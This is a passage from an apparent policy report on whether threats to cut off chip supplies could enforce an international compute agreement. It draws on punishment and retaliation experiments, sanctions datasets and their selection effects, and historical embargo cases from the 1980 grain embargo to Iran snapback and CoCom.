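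The two results may be compatible. Without punishment, Nikiforakis and Normann's players contributed 23 percent of their money, whereas the online players already contributed 73 percent, so a stronger penalty had less room to raise contributions online. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed a real effect of price. Their finding about communication is probably more relevant to compute, since governments that sign an agreement can talk to each other and Nikiforakis and Normann's players could not.

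### When the target can strike back

In Fehr and Gächter's game, and in Nikiforakis and Normann's, punished players never learned who had punished them, so punishers did not have to fear retaliation. A state that lost its chip supply would know who had cut it off and could retaliate.

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, kept most of Fehr and Gächter's rules but added a third stage, in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to retaliate. In fixed groups, they retaliated after 30 percent of punishments, and about 85 percent of the time the retaliation was at least as severe as the original punishment. Contributions in these groups averaged 8.4 tokens, falling from about 12 at the start to about 3 at the end. The average was 3.5 when nobody could punish and 14.8 in a control session that allowed punishment but not retaliation.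 In reshuffled groups, punishment made little difference to contributions, and in one of the three sessions they were lower with punishment than without it.

Retaliation weakened enforcement in two ways. Players punished less often, even though they faced more free riding than Fehr and Gächter's players did. Punishment was also less effective, since only 30 percent of punished players in the fixed groups gave more afterwards, compared with 89 percent of Fehr and Gächter's. Even punished players who never retaliated were slow to give more, perhaps because they could see that the others were reluctant to fight. One player spent most of his money on 77 punishment points without getting his group to contribute more, whereas in the reputation models an enforcer that is plainly stubborn always gets compliance.

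In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) attributes retaliation against punishers partly to strategy and partly to a desire for revenge. Groups in which punished members could retaliate earned less than groups with no punishment.

These were short games, and cooperation holds up better in longer ones. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups played 30 rounds. Players kept the same identity throughout and could keep retaliating for as long as they could pay. They could also punish people who had failed to punish. Each unit spent on punishment did three units of damage. Contributions averaged 12.6 tokens, close to the 13.5 in groups where victims could not retaliate and well above the 5.2 in groups without punishment.

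In the second half of the game, players earned 27.7 tokens a round if punished players couldn't retaliate, 24.3 if they could, and 22.7 if nobody could punish. With only ten groups of each kind, the gap between the last two figures could easily be chance. Where retaliation was possible, some players started feuds, and spending on punishment never declined as it did where punished players couldn't retaliate. Most players kept contributing, but the feuds used up much of what their group gained from the contributions.

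*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* also gave players fixed identities and found no sign that retaliation reduced cooperation, but it compared its results with earlier experiments instead of running its own control. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could communicate.

Governments resemble the players in these two later experiments more than those in the first, because they know each other, expect to deal with each other for a long time and can negotiate. Retaliation may therefore erode the benefits of a compute agreement more than it deters members from enforcing it. How much that matters depends on the size of the benefits. Full cooperation in these games raised a player's income from 20 tokens to 32, and a feud can easily use up that gain. If an agreement prevented a catastrophe, its members could still be better off even after a long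 trade war.

In the laboratory, everyone also had the same power to punish and retaliate. Nikiforakis suspects that free riders outside the laboratory are often stronger than the people they exploit, which would make punishment even rarer.

### Building a reputation and breaking a promise

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran Selten's chain-store game as an experiment. One player was a monopolist who faced a different potential entrant in each of eight periods. A "strong" monopolist earned more by fighting an entrant, while a "weak" one earned more in that period by sharing the market. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, as reputation theory predicts.

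They did so even when the experimenters had included no strong monopolists for them to imitate, perhaps because the players already had their own doubts about each other. But *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* rejects several of the more detailed predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model. The belief thresholds calculated earlier for a compute enforcer come from that model, so they are a better guide to the direction of effects than to their size.

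Other experiments on price wars have had mixed results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe one that produced no price wars, even under very favourable conditions, and another that did. Later researchers couldn't reproduce the second result using the same design, though they did get price wars in a simpler version. Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter varied the number of entrants in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011). Their players generally invested in a reputation and profited from it, but some didn't respond to the number of entrants as the model predicted.

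Survey experiments test a different part of the theory, the political penalty that leaders face at home for making an empty threat. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz told American adults about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the outcome was the same. This supports Fearon's idea that a public threat makes it harder for a leader to back down. But the president in the story spared the country a war by backing down, and respondents had no personal losses to consider, as some voters would in a dispute over chips.

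### From students to governments

Punishing cost these players very little. Even in the version of Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment where players spent the most on punishment, they gave up about 50 pence each over ten rounds, while average earnings were £11.10. Students' willingness to give up 50 pence out of anger may not carry over to a country that would lose billions of dollars. Players also generally did less damage when punishing cost them more.

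A student who punishes in these experiments decides alone, pays personally and is angry at the time. A minister who orders a compute cutoff spends other people's money, which might make punishing easier. The chip company that loses the sales has no particular reason to be angry with the target, which is its customer. None of these experiments separates the person who decides to punish from the person who pays, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

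The results of these experiments are also hard to apply, even to similar games. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics, six of whom had published on games of this type, to predict how groups would do under punishment in 20 new versions of the game. Their average forecast was barely better than guessing the same result every time. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns of a "large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". These experiments therefore don't show that a chip cutoff would work if it hurt the target three times as much as the enforcer.

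The experiments are more informative about what the target of a threat can safely assume. Free riders in Fehr and Gächter's experiments gave more as soon as others could punish them, because they correctly expected people to punish even at a loss to themselves. A government planning to break a compute agreement could likewise be wrong to count on getting away with it, even if it calculates that a cutoff would be a pure loss for the enforcer.

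## Statistical studies of sanction threats

Governments have threatened each other with economic sanctions more than a thousand times since 1945, and political scientists have recorded who gave in. These records concern ministers and national economies rather than students in experiments with a few pounds at stake. But governments choose whom to threaten, and researchers can only count the threats they know about, so a simple success rate can be very misleading.

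### What the datasets count

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott built the collection of sanctions cases that most early studies used. Its 1990 edition covers 116 cases. The three researchers give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the enforcer wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They count a case as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, and 34 percent of the cases meet that standard. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, notes that Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and counted only 5 percent as successes, so the success rate depends heavily on the definition. The collection also includes a rating of the enforcer's cost, on a four-point scale from a net gain to a major loss. Only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

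The current version of the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. A threat can be an official's statement, a draft law, or an existing law that will impose sanctions if the target does something specific. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) reports that governments went on to impose sanctions in 60 percent of the cases. The target gave in at least partly in 27 percent, or 40 percent counting negotiated settlements.

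TIES covers only restrictions that come with a demand. A compute cutoff that enforced a limit on training would qualify, but most American chip controls on China probably would not, because the US government has not said what change in Chinese policy would end them.

The TIES coders read news coverage and histories and judged whether the expected harm to the enforcer's economy was minor, major or severe. They nearly always chose minor. The average and spread that Walentek and colleagues report imply that, of the 875 rated cases, 45 were major and 2 were severe. The coders rated the expected harm to the target's economy as major or severe in 185 of 863 cases.

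The more recent Global Sanctions Data Base lists sanctions that governments have imposed since 1950 and classifies them by type, objective and outcome. It omits threats that ended without sanctions and does not rate the cost to the enforcer, which economists usually estimate by matching the cases with trade figures. It is therefore more useful for measuring how sanctions affect trade than for studying when threats are believable.

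### The selection effect

Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with sanctions, and 50 give in at once. Of the 50 that refuse, the governments take no action against 20 and impose sanctions on 30, and 9 of those 30 eventually give in. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 30 percent, although the governments got their way 59 times out of 100. The 30 imposed cases are the hard ones, because the targets that were easy to persuade gave in before sanctions were imposed.

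The same distortion, called the selection effect, can hide the reasons for success. Let half of the 100 threats promise severe harm and half mild harm:

| | Gave in at once | Enforcer let it go | Sanctions imposed | Gave in after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 40 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Mild harm | 10 | 20 | 20 | 6 |

Among all the threats, 86 percent of those involving severe harm to the target worked, compared with 32 percent of those involving mild harm. Among the cases where sanctions were imposed, 30 percent of targets gave in whether the harm was severe or mild, so harm to the target appears irrelevant if only those cases are counted.

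Drezner tested whether real data look like this. Threats over security are hard to find because targets that give in and enforcers that back down both want to hide it, so he studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where threats leave a public record. Many of these disputes ended before any sanctions, and he found that the targets in them made significantly larger concessions than targets that were sanctioned. He concludes that scholars who studied only imposed sanctions had undervalued economic coercion.

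Drezner shows how much the count depends on where researchers look. One standard list had five cases of Russian sanctions in the 1990s, with a success rate of 40 percent. His own search of the same years found 39 Russian threats or sanctions, 59 percent of them successful.

Some scholars object that we can learn little about security disputes, where more is at stake, from disputes over tuna nets and tariffs. Drezner replies that most of Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's cases also involved modest demands. That supports his comparison with their data, but it gives little reason to apply his findings to a demand as large as stopping the training of a frontier model.

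TIES gives a fuller picture of what happens after a threat. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, follow 625 threats for which the data are complete:

| Stage | Cases | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 625 | – |
| Target gave in before sanctions | 134 | 21% |
| Target refused | 491 | 79% |
| Enforcer then imposed sanctions | 285 | 58% |
| Target gave in after sanctions | 93 | 33% |

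Targets gave in 227 times, and 59 percent of those concessions came before any sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss most of them. But unlike in the example, imposed sanctions succeeded at a higher rate than threats. One likely reason is that enforcers tend to drop the threats they expect to fail. Another is that many threats are vague. In one sample from the same data, about 70 percent of threats left out what the target had to do, what would happen if it refused, or both.

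In the table, enforcers acted after 58 percent of refusals, which gives a rough measure of how often governments bluff. A target with the payoffs used earlier in this report would comply if it thought the chance of a cutoff was above 28 percent, so the average threat would be credible enough to deter it. Enforcers may have been more likely to act against the targets that gave in, since many of those targets presumably had good reason to believe the threat. The rate may be much lower for threats that would badly hurt the enforcer.

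Even TIES leaves out the most effective threats. If a treaty made a compute cutoff the penalty for exceeding a training limit and every member stayed under the limit, no official would need to threaten anyone, and there might be no case to record.

### Why some threats succeed

A target may give in because the sanctions would hurt, because the threat convinces it that the enforcer is serious, or because it knows the enforcer's leaders would suffer at home if they backed down. Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013) tested the first two explanations in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats* by fitting a model of the two governments' choices directly to data on threats. They found robust support for the first, as threats worked when the target depended more heavily on the relationship and the enforcer could exploit this. They found no evidence that threats worked by convincing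 the target that the enforcer was serious.

Imposing sanctions doesn't seem to reveal much resolve either. Researchers who fitted a signalling game to past sanctions estimated that targets initially put the chance of the enforcer escalating further at about 41 percent on average. Their estimate hardly changed when the enforcer imposed sanctions, but it changed much more after a military challenge. This is because most sanctions hurt the enforcer too little for the target to tell a resolute government from a bluffing one, which fits the earlier argument about cutoffs. A cutoff of chips to China might tell the target more, because it would hurt the enforcer far more than the typical sanction in these data.

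Walentek and colleagues tested all three explanations together. They measured harm to the target with the TIES ratings. They measured information about resolve by counting the steps between enforcer and target in a network of the world's military alliances, on the theory that governments with close diplomatic ties know each other's intentions better. They used the enforcer's democracy score to measure how much backing down would hurt the enforcer's leader, because voters can punish a leader who makes empty threats.

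Among 280 cases that ended without sanctions, each step up in expected harm to the target multiplied the threat's odds of success by 5.9. A threat with a 25 percent chance of success when the expected harm was minor would have a 66 percent chance if it were major. Alliance distance and democracy had no clear effect on whether threats succeeded. But when Walentek and colleagues compared threats with imposed sanctions, using 556 and 536 cases, threats did relatively better if the two governments were close allies or the enforcer was democratic.

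The figure of 5.9 is probably too high. The 280 cases include those where the target gave in or the enforcer backed down, but not those where the target refused and was sanctioned. According to Morgan and Kobayashi, enforcers are more likely to carry out a threat that would hurt the target badly. The sample therefore leaves out many of the severe threats that failed. In the larger sample, harm to the target still roughly triples the odds of success once sanctions are in force, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

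The alliance measure also works poorly for the United States and China, the most important case for compute. They have no alliance, so they score as badly informed about each other, although each employs thousands of people to study the other's intentions. Beijing also couldn't learn through diplomacy what the American government doesn't know itself, such as how long it would tolerate a shortage of magnets.

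### Whether follow-through pays later

The chain-store models predict that an enforcer that has carried out its threats before will get compliance more easily later. Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, tested this on 275 threats that 30 governments made between 1971 and 2000. For each threat, she scored the enforcer from 0 to 1 on how consistently it had carried out earlier threats when targets defied it, across all targets and disputes.

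With other factors at typical values, an enforcer with an average record (0.69) had a 29 percent chance of getting a concession or a settlement without imposing sanctions, and an enforcer with a record of 0.86 had a 38 percent chance. Walentek and colleagues instead measured the strength of the enforcer's commitment to its past sanctions, and found that each step up on a three-step scale about doubled the odds that a threat would succeed.

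These results can be consistent with the finding that threats don't reveal resolve, because a target that already knows the enforcer's record learns less from another threat. For compute, the enforcer's behaviour in the years before a violation would then matter more than what it says afterwards.

The correlation could have another cause, since governments that choose their disputes carefully will tend both to carry out their threats and to win. It also comes mostly from threats that would have done the enforcer little harm. If the United States reliably carries out sanctions against small economies, its threats against other small economies may become more credible. The data contain too few threats that would have seriously hurt the enforcer to show whether the same record would make threats against China more credible. China can also judge from its own experience, since the United States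 repeatedly threatened in the 1990s to withdraw China's normal trade status over human rights and never did.

Clear threats succeeded even more often in Kleinberg's sample. The chance of success rose from 29 to 44 percent when the enforcer spelled out what the target had to change and mentioned sanctions as the consequence. A treaty could easily provide that clarity by listing the violations and the penalty for each. But some of the effect may arise because governments are vague when they lack support at home for sanctions, and better drafting would not create that support.

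### A test that the bargaining model failed

Most models in this report assume that each side watches the other and works out what it will do next. Morgan and Kobayashi doubt that sanctions work this way. They tested previously untested predictions from a bargaining model that Morgan co-wrote in 1999.

In the model, the enforcer doesn't know whether the target is tough and would endure sanctions indefinitely, or weak and would give in once they started. A weak target sometimes refuses at first, hoping the enforcer will think it is tough and give up. This bluff is more tempting when sanctions would hurt the enforcer badly, so threats of such sanctions should succeed less often. But the sanctions should succeed more often if imposed, because more of the targets that refused were bluffing. The model also implies that enforcers should hesitate to impose sanctions that would devastate the target,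 since only a tough target would have refused when threatened with them.

The prediction about threats had the most support. In disputes that did not concern security, a threat had an estimated 23 percent chance of success if the expected harm to the enforcer was minor and 8 percent if it was major or severe. This is the most direct statistical evidence that self-harm weakens threats, but it is fragile. When Morgan and Kobayashi added controls for trade, alliances and type of government, which reduced the sample to 434 threats, the estimated effect was nearly as large but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Since TIES as a whole has only 47 cases of major or severe self-harm, the 8 percent can represent at most about four successful threats.

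The other predictions failed. Imposed sanctions were not more successful when they also hurt the enforcer. Enforcers were more likely to carry out threats that would hurt the target badly, with an estimated 66 percent chance, compared with 55 percent for other threats. Threats worked less often when the issue was important to the enforcer. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that enforcers and targets give each other much less attention than the theory assumes.

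Some of these failures are less damaging than they look. Morgan and Kobayashi count an issue as important to the enforcer if it concerns military action, territory or the supply of weapons, but they count all three as important to the target too. A target that cares a great deal about an issue has a reason to refuse that could easily outweigh the enforcer's determination. The test of self-harm after sanctions begin has even fewer cases that were costly to the enforcer than the test at the threat stage, so it could miss a real effect.

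Their alternative explanation is still worth taking seriously. Like Bapat and Kwon's model, it gives firms a central role. When a government bans trade, most of the damage to the target comes while its firms look for other suppliers and customers or close down, so a ban on $3 million of yearly trade doesn't cost the target $3 million every year. After that, the target gains little by giving in, because restarting the old trade would mean adjusting again. It may also resist at the start to see whether the enforcer polices the ban. On this account, the outcome depends on how strictly the enforcer applies the law in the first few months.

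Chips partly fit this account. A target that lost Nvidia's chips could not adjust in a few months, so the damage would last for years and keep giving it a reason to negotiate. But each chip factory it built in the meantime would make regaining access to foreign chips less valuable. A cutoff would probably have the most influence in its early years, before many of those factories were finished.

### The enforcer's own cost

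Studies disagree on whether sanctions succeed more often, less often or equally often when they hurt the enforcer. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, suspected that the answer depended on which other factors each study included. They ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors, 262,143 in all, on 842 cases from TIES. Harm to the target was significantly associated with success in every regression that included it. The estimated effect of harm to the enforcer was positive in about half the regressions that included it and negative in the rest, and was usually too small to distinguish from zero.

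This doesn't show that harm to the enforcer has no effect, because the rating puts nearly every case in the same category and leaves little variation to analyse. Kleinberg instead used the enforcer's trade with the target, which varies more, and found that an enforcer whose dependence on that trade was one standard deviation above average had a 22 percent chance of success, compared with 29 percent at the average. This moderate reduction comes from a small change within the range of ordinary trade disputes, so a linear extrapolation to a cutoff that might close car factories would be unreliable.

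Costly threats are rare partly because governments avoid making them. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that a government that expects few future disputes with the target will threaten it only if sanctions would cost the enforcer very little. A government that expects many disputes will make costly threats too, but its target will concede less, because it fears that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute. The costly threats in the data therefore come disproportionately from disputes between rivals. Some of them may have failed because of the rivalry and not because of the harm to the enforcer, and the two are hard to separate with 47 cases. An American threat to cut off China's chips would involve both rivalry and harm to the enforcer.

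Fear of retaliation doesn't always stop the weaker side. Mertens calculates in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* that 21 percent of sanctions in the TIES dataset come from coalitions with fewer material resources than their target. He argues that the backing of an international organisation makes retaliation less likely, because a target that struck back might face a wider coalition and would look less justified. Bapat and colleagues found that sanctions were consistently more successful when they went through an international institution. Kleinberg found no such benefit for threats, and weak evidence of the opposite, but she excluded cases involving the European Union and only a tenth of her sample had institutional backing. On balance, this evidence favours having an international body, rather than Washington alone, declare a violation of a compute agreement.

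Bapat and colleagues also found that threats to restrict exports to the target tended to succeed less often than other threats, although the effect was statistically uncertain in about half the regressions. This is less encouraging for a chip cutoff, which is an export restriction. But most exports are goods that the target can buy elsewhere, and the data do not separate these from goods that it cannot.

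Few of the cases in these studies resemble a near-monopoly. Researchers usually measure a target's dependence by the value of its trade with the enforcer. ASML's sales to China are tiny relative to the Chinese economy, so by this measure China would hardly depend on them. In one check, Walentek and colleagues used a measure that accounts for market power, and found that both threats and sanctions failed more often when the target had more market power relative to the enforcer. This fits the idea of a chokepoint, but the measure compares whole economies rather than the supply of a single product.

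The ratings of the enforcer's cost have a similar weakness, because they describe expected harm to the national economy, which can be minor even when a few firms lose a great deal. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026), which measures what supporting Ukraine cost the countries imposing sanctions, warns that some groups can suffer concentrated losses even when the economy as a whole holds up well. The ratings also leave out the enforcer's loss of future leverage.

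TIES counts a case as a success if the target eventually gives way. Its data end in 2005, and most of the disputes concern trade practices, where a concession is still worth having a year late. Delay matters more with a fast-moving technology like AI. If a government finished training a forbidden model, lost its chip supply and then promised never to do it again, the case would count as a success even though the promise came too late to prevent the training.

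## Six historical cases of costly enforcement

Penalties that badly hurt the enforcer are too rare for us to learn much about them from the sanctions data, but auditors, lawyers and historians have documented several in detail. Of the six cases here, two are embargoes that governments chose after the offence, and two involve penalties already set out in the rules. The last two arose within existing regimes, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

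### The American grain embargo, 1980–81

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. On 4 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter suspended grain shipments to the Soviet Union beyond the 8 million tonnes a year that an earlier agreement guaranteed. The suspension stopped about 18 million tonnes of corn, wheat and soybean products that exporters had already agreed to sell, according to *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain Sales Suspension* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Officials told the auditors that the suspension was meant to show Moscow it could not invade a country and expect normal trade.

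The United States had supplied 74 percent of Soviet grain imports in the year to June 1979, so it passed Fishman's first test for a chokepoint, but it failed the second because other countries also grow grain. Argentina refused to cooperate. Australia, Canada and the European Community promised only to keep their sales at "traditional or historic levels", which in practice meant at least as much as in any earlier year. The CIA's *USSR: Adjusting to the US Grain Embargo* (1981) estimated that the Soviet Union replaced half of the 17 million tonnes of American wheat and corn it lost in the year to September 1980. Soviet meat production fell by 3 percent. By February 1981 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to import as much grain over the following year as its ports could handle, whether or not the embargo continued.

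Washington tried to spare its farmers the cost. It took over exporters' Soviet contracts, worth about $2.4 billion, and resold them at a provisional loss of about $475 million. It also bought 8.3 million tonnes of wheat and corn from farmers and grain elevators for $978 million. *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986), by the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service, concluded that such help more than offset the immediate damage to farmers, and that the embargo barely changed total U.S. exports.

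Farmers wanted the embargo lifted anyway. The auditors found that the department took almost six months to complete its purchases, and that the way it made them held back the recovery of prices. Many farmers would therefore have noticed the lower price well before any of the money reached them.

Ronald Reagan promised during his election campaign to end the grain embargo, and he did so on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1981), he said that the policy had "unfairly singled out" American farmers and that he had waited three months so that Moscow would not see the decision as weakness. Some allies saw it that way anyway. Gutman wrote in *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*, a Reuters report from the following month, that Reagan had overruled his secretary of state and that NATO's secretary-general had publicly complained of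 a weakened American position.

The embargo had a clearer effect on the next dispute, where its cost made a second embargo much less believable. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan postponed talks on a new long-term grain agreement but kept selling grain. In July 1982 he promised that American farmers would not "bear alone" the burdens of policy toward the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1982).

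Lost future sales are harder to measure. *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports* (Zeimetz, 1987) found that the American share of the Soviet market fell immediately and substantially, but attributed its continued weakness in later years to other causes, including competition from other exporters. A farmdoc daily article (2018) notes that Washington had also halted some exports in 1973, 1974 and 1975, and says the four interruptions together probably did more harm than any one of them.

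The best alternative explanation to farm pressure is that the embargo had stopped working. If the Soviet Union was going to get its grain anyway, even a government under no pressure from farmers might have ended the embargo. The timing favours domestic politics, since Reagan had promised to end it before the CIA reported. But farmers would have found it harder to attack a policy that was visibly hurting Moscow.

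### Europe's sanctions on Russia from 2022

Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions if it invaded Ukraine, but it launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The European Union then froze Russian central bank reserves, cut some Russian banks off from the main international payment-messaging network and banned a growing list of exports to Russia. It demanded that Russia end the war and withdraw.

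Energy was difficult to sanction because Europe depended on Russia for it. The EU banned Russian coal in April 2022 but gave buyers until August to stop importing it. In June it agreed to ban seaborne crude oil from December and refined products from February 2023. Pipeline oil was exempt, mainly for the benefit of Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which had no easy alternative. The EU did not ban pipeline gas at first.

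Russia itself cut off most of the gas. In August 2022 the benchmark European gas price rose above €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times the normal price before 2021. Households and heavy industry paid much of the added cost, and governments set aside hundreds of billions of euros to protect them. The IMF found that the switch away from Russian gas slowed European growth, which suggests that the protection was incomplete.

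The sanctions were legally easy to drop. Most of them lapse unless every member government agrees to renew them, usually every six months, so a single government could have ended them. Hungary repeatedly threatened to do so and won concessions in return, but the governments renewed the main sanctions at each deadline through 2025. In December 2025 they moved the frozen central bank assets, the most valuable part of the package, onto a legal basis that did not need unanimous renewal, apparently to avoid relying on every government's cooperation.

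The exemptions and delays helped hold this coalition together. A ban on all Russian energy in March 2022 would have needed the votes of governments whose refineries had no other supply. But the delays also gave Russia months to find buyers in India and China. Europe kept paying for Russian fuel while it armed Ukraine, and Russia did not withdraw.

Europe's persistence with the sanctions is weaker evidence than it looks that governments will accept harm to themselves. Much of the harm came from Russia's decision to stop gas deliveries, and lifting the sanctions would not have reliably restored them. Keeping the sanctions cost Europe less each year once it had built new import terminals and signed contracts with other suppliers. European governments also had far more at stake than the United States did in Afghanistan. The invasion was nearby, and several of them feared it might reach their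 own territory, which would explain their persistence even without well-designed exemptions.

### The Glenn Amendment

The Glenn Amendment, an American law, was supposed to leave the president no choice. It requires the president to impose sanctions "forthwith" on any country that sets off a nuclear device, except the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. As written in 1998, the law gave the president no power to waive the sanctions unilaterally and no procedure for ending them (Grimmett, 2001, *Nuclear Sanctions*). The president could delay them once, for 30 days of congressional session.

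India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan did so on 28 and 30 May. President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May, without using the delay. The sanctions stopped most aid, arms sales, government credit and American bank loans to the two governments, and required the United States to oppose loans to them from bodies such as the World Bank. Nobody had invoked the law before. The certain penalty had not deterred either country, which fits the earlier arithmetic showing that such a penalty fails if the target values the violation enough.

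Congress first eased the sanctions to protect wheat sales. The law exempted food exports and private bank loans to pay for them, but not government credit guarantees, which American farmers needed to compete for sales in Pakistan. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and it planned to hold auctions in mid-July. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, the Senate skipped its usual committee review and voted 98–0 to exempt the guarantees for one year. Senator Mitch McConnell said that cutting off sales would make no difference to dinner tables in Islamabad, "but it sure will in Topeka". The exemption became law on 14 July, 45 days after the sanctions on Pakistan began.

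In October 1998, Congress let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. In October 1999, it made the waiver power permanent and extended it to older sanctions that had applied to Pakistan since 1990. This left Pakistan in a better legal position than before its tests, although its army had just overthrown the elected government. The restrictions on arms and sensitive technology lasted longest. President George W. Bush waived them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, even though neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear weapons.

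Farmers were only part of the reason for this. The Arms Control Association also describes a growing Indian-American community, an India caucus that by mid-1999 included more than a quarter of the House of Representatives, and American companies interested in the Indian market. Some senators feared that sanctions would bankrupt a country that now had nuclear weapons. Nobody could undo the tests, so there was also little left to enforce. These reasons could explain the waivers of 1998 and 1999, but not why Congress acted first, and within weeks, to exempt credit for wheat. The House debate on that exemption hardly touched on nuclear weapons.

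In commitment theory, the penalty was a weak commitment because Congress had bound the president but not itself. A later majority could remove the penalty as easily as an earlier one had created it, and the president was glad to sign.

### Snapback against Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a stronger enforcement mechanism. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for the United Nations Security Council lifting its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia and China, as permanent members of the Council, could veto any resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted rather than on restoring them.

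The procedure, known as snapback, works as follows:

1. A country that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to perform its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Because the vote was on whether to continue sanctions relief, rather than whether to end it, Britain, France or the United States could end the relief with a veto, and Russia and China could not use theirs to preserve it.

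Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September. No country had to use a veto to restore them, but a conventional resolution to reimpose them would almost certainly have been vetoed.

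Snapback is automatic only after a government chooses to start it, so it can go unused for years. France told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, yet the three governments waited until 2025 to complain formally. They had to act before 18 October 2025, when their power to trigger snapback would expire, but they offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations.

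Triggering snapback did little harm to the European governments that used it. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which had already driven most European companies out of Iran. The main risk was that Iran would retaliate by cooperating even less with inspectors. The case is therefore good evidence that a reversed vote can get past a veto, but it tells us almost nothing about whether governments would let such a clause operate when it hurt them.

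Russia and China deny that the sanctions are legally back. Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", as reported in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia holds that the Council resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, which removed the matter from the Council's agenda. China blames the American withdrawal for the breakdown, and Iran calls the reimposition void. The Western governments hold that every UN member must comply with the sanctions.

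The drafters made the sanctions' return automatic but left their monitoring dependent on ordinary votes, which the two dissenters could block. The revived sanctions included a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council has to appoint the experts by consensus and never did. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Eleven members had voted for the extension. The sanctions stayed in force without independent monitoring, according to i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026).

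Iran did not return to compliance either. A week before that veto, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The snapback clause may have had little to do with Iran's noncompliance, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which gave Iran a separate reason to shut inspectors out. European governments could also have restored their own sanctions without the UN, so a sceptic could say snapback mostly added legal authority to pressure Iran would have faced anyway.

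### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The closest historical precedent for joint control of advanced technology is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep the Soviet bloc from getting military technology and dual-use goods such as computers, which have both civilian and military applications. CoCom members agreed on lists of banned items, but Lind and Mastanduno stress in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement", not a treaty. Each member had to police its own firms.

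Members could ask for permission to sell a listed item, and during the 1970s they requested thousands of exceptions a year. As the United States requested more, the other members did too. Soviet agents stole or bought much of the technology that remained under embargo. The US Defense Department calculated that these acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno rely on, found that the embargo still probably slowed Soviet military progress. Lind and Mastanduno attribute more of the gap to the Soviet economy's poor use of the technology it obtained than to the embargo.

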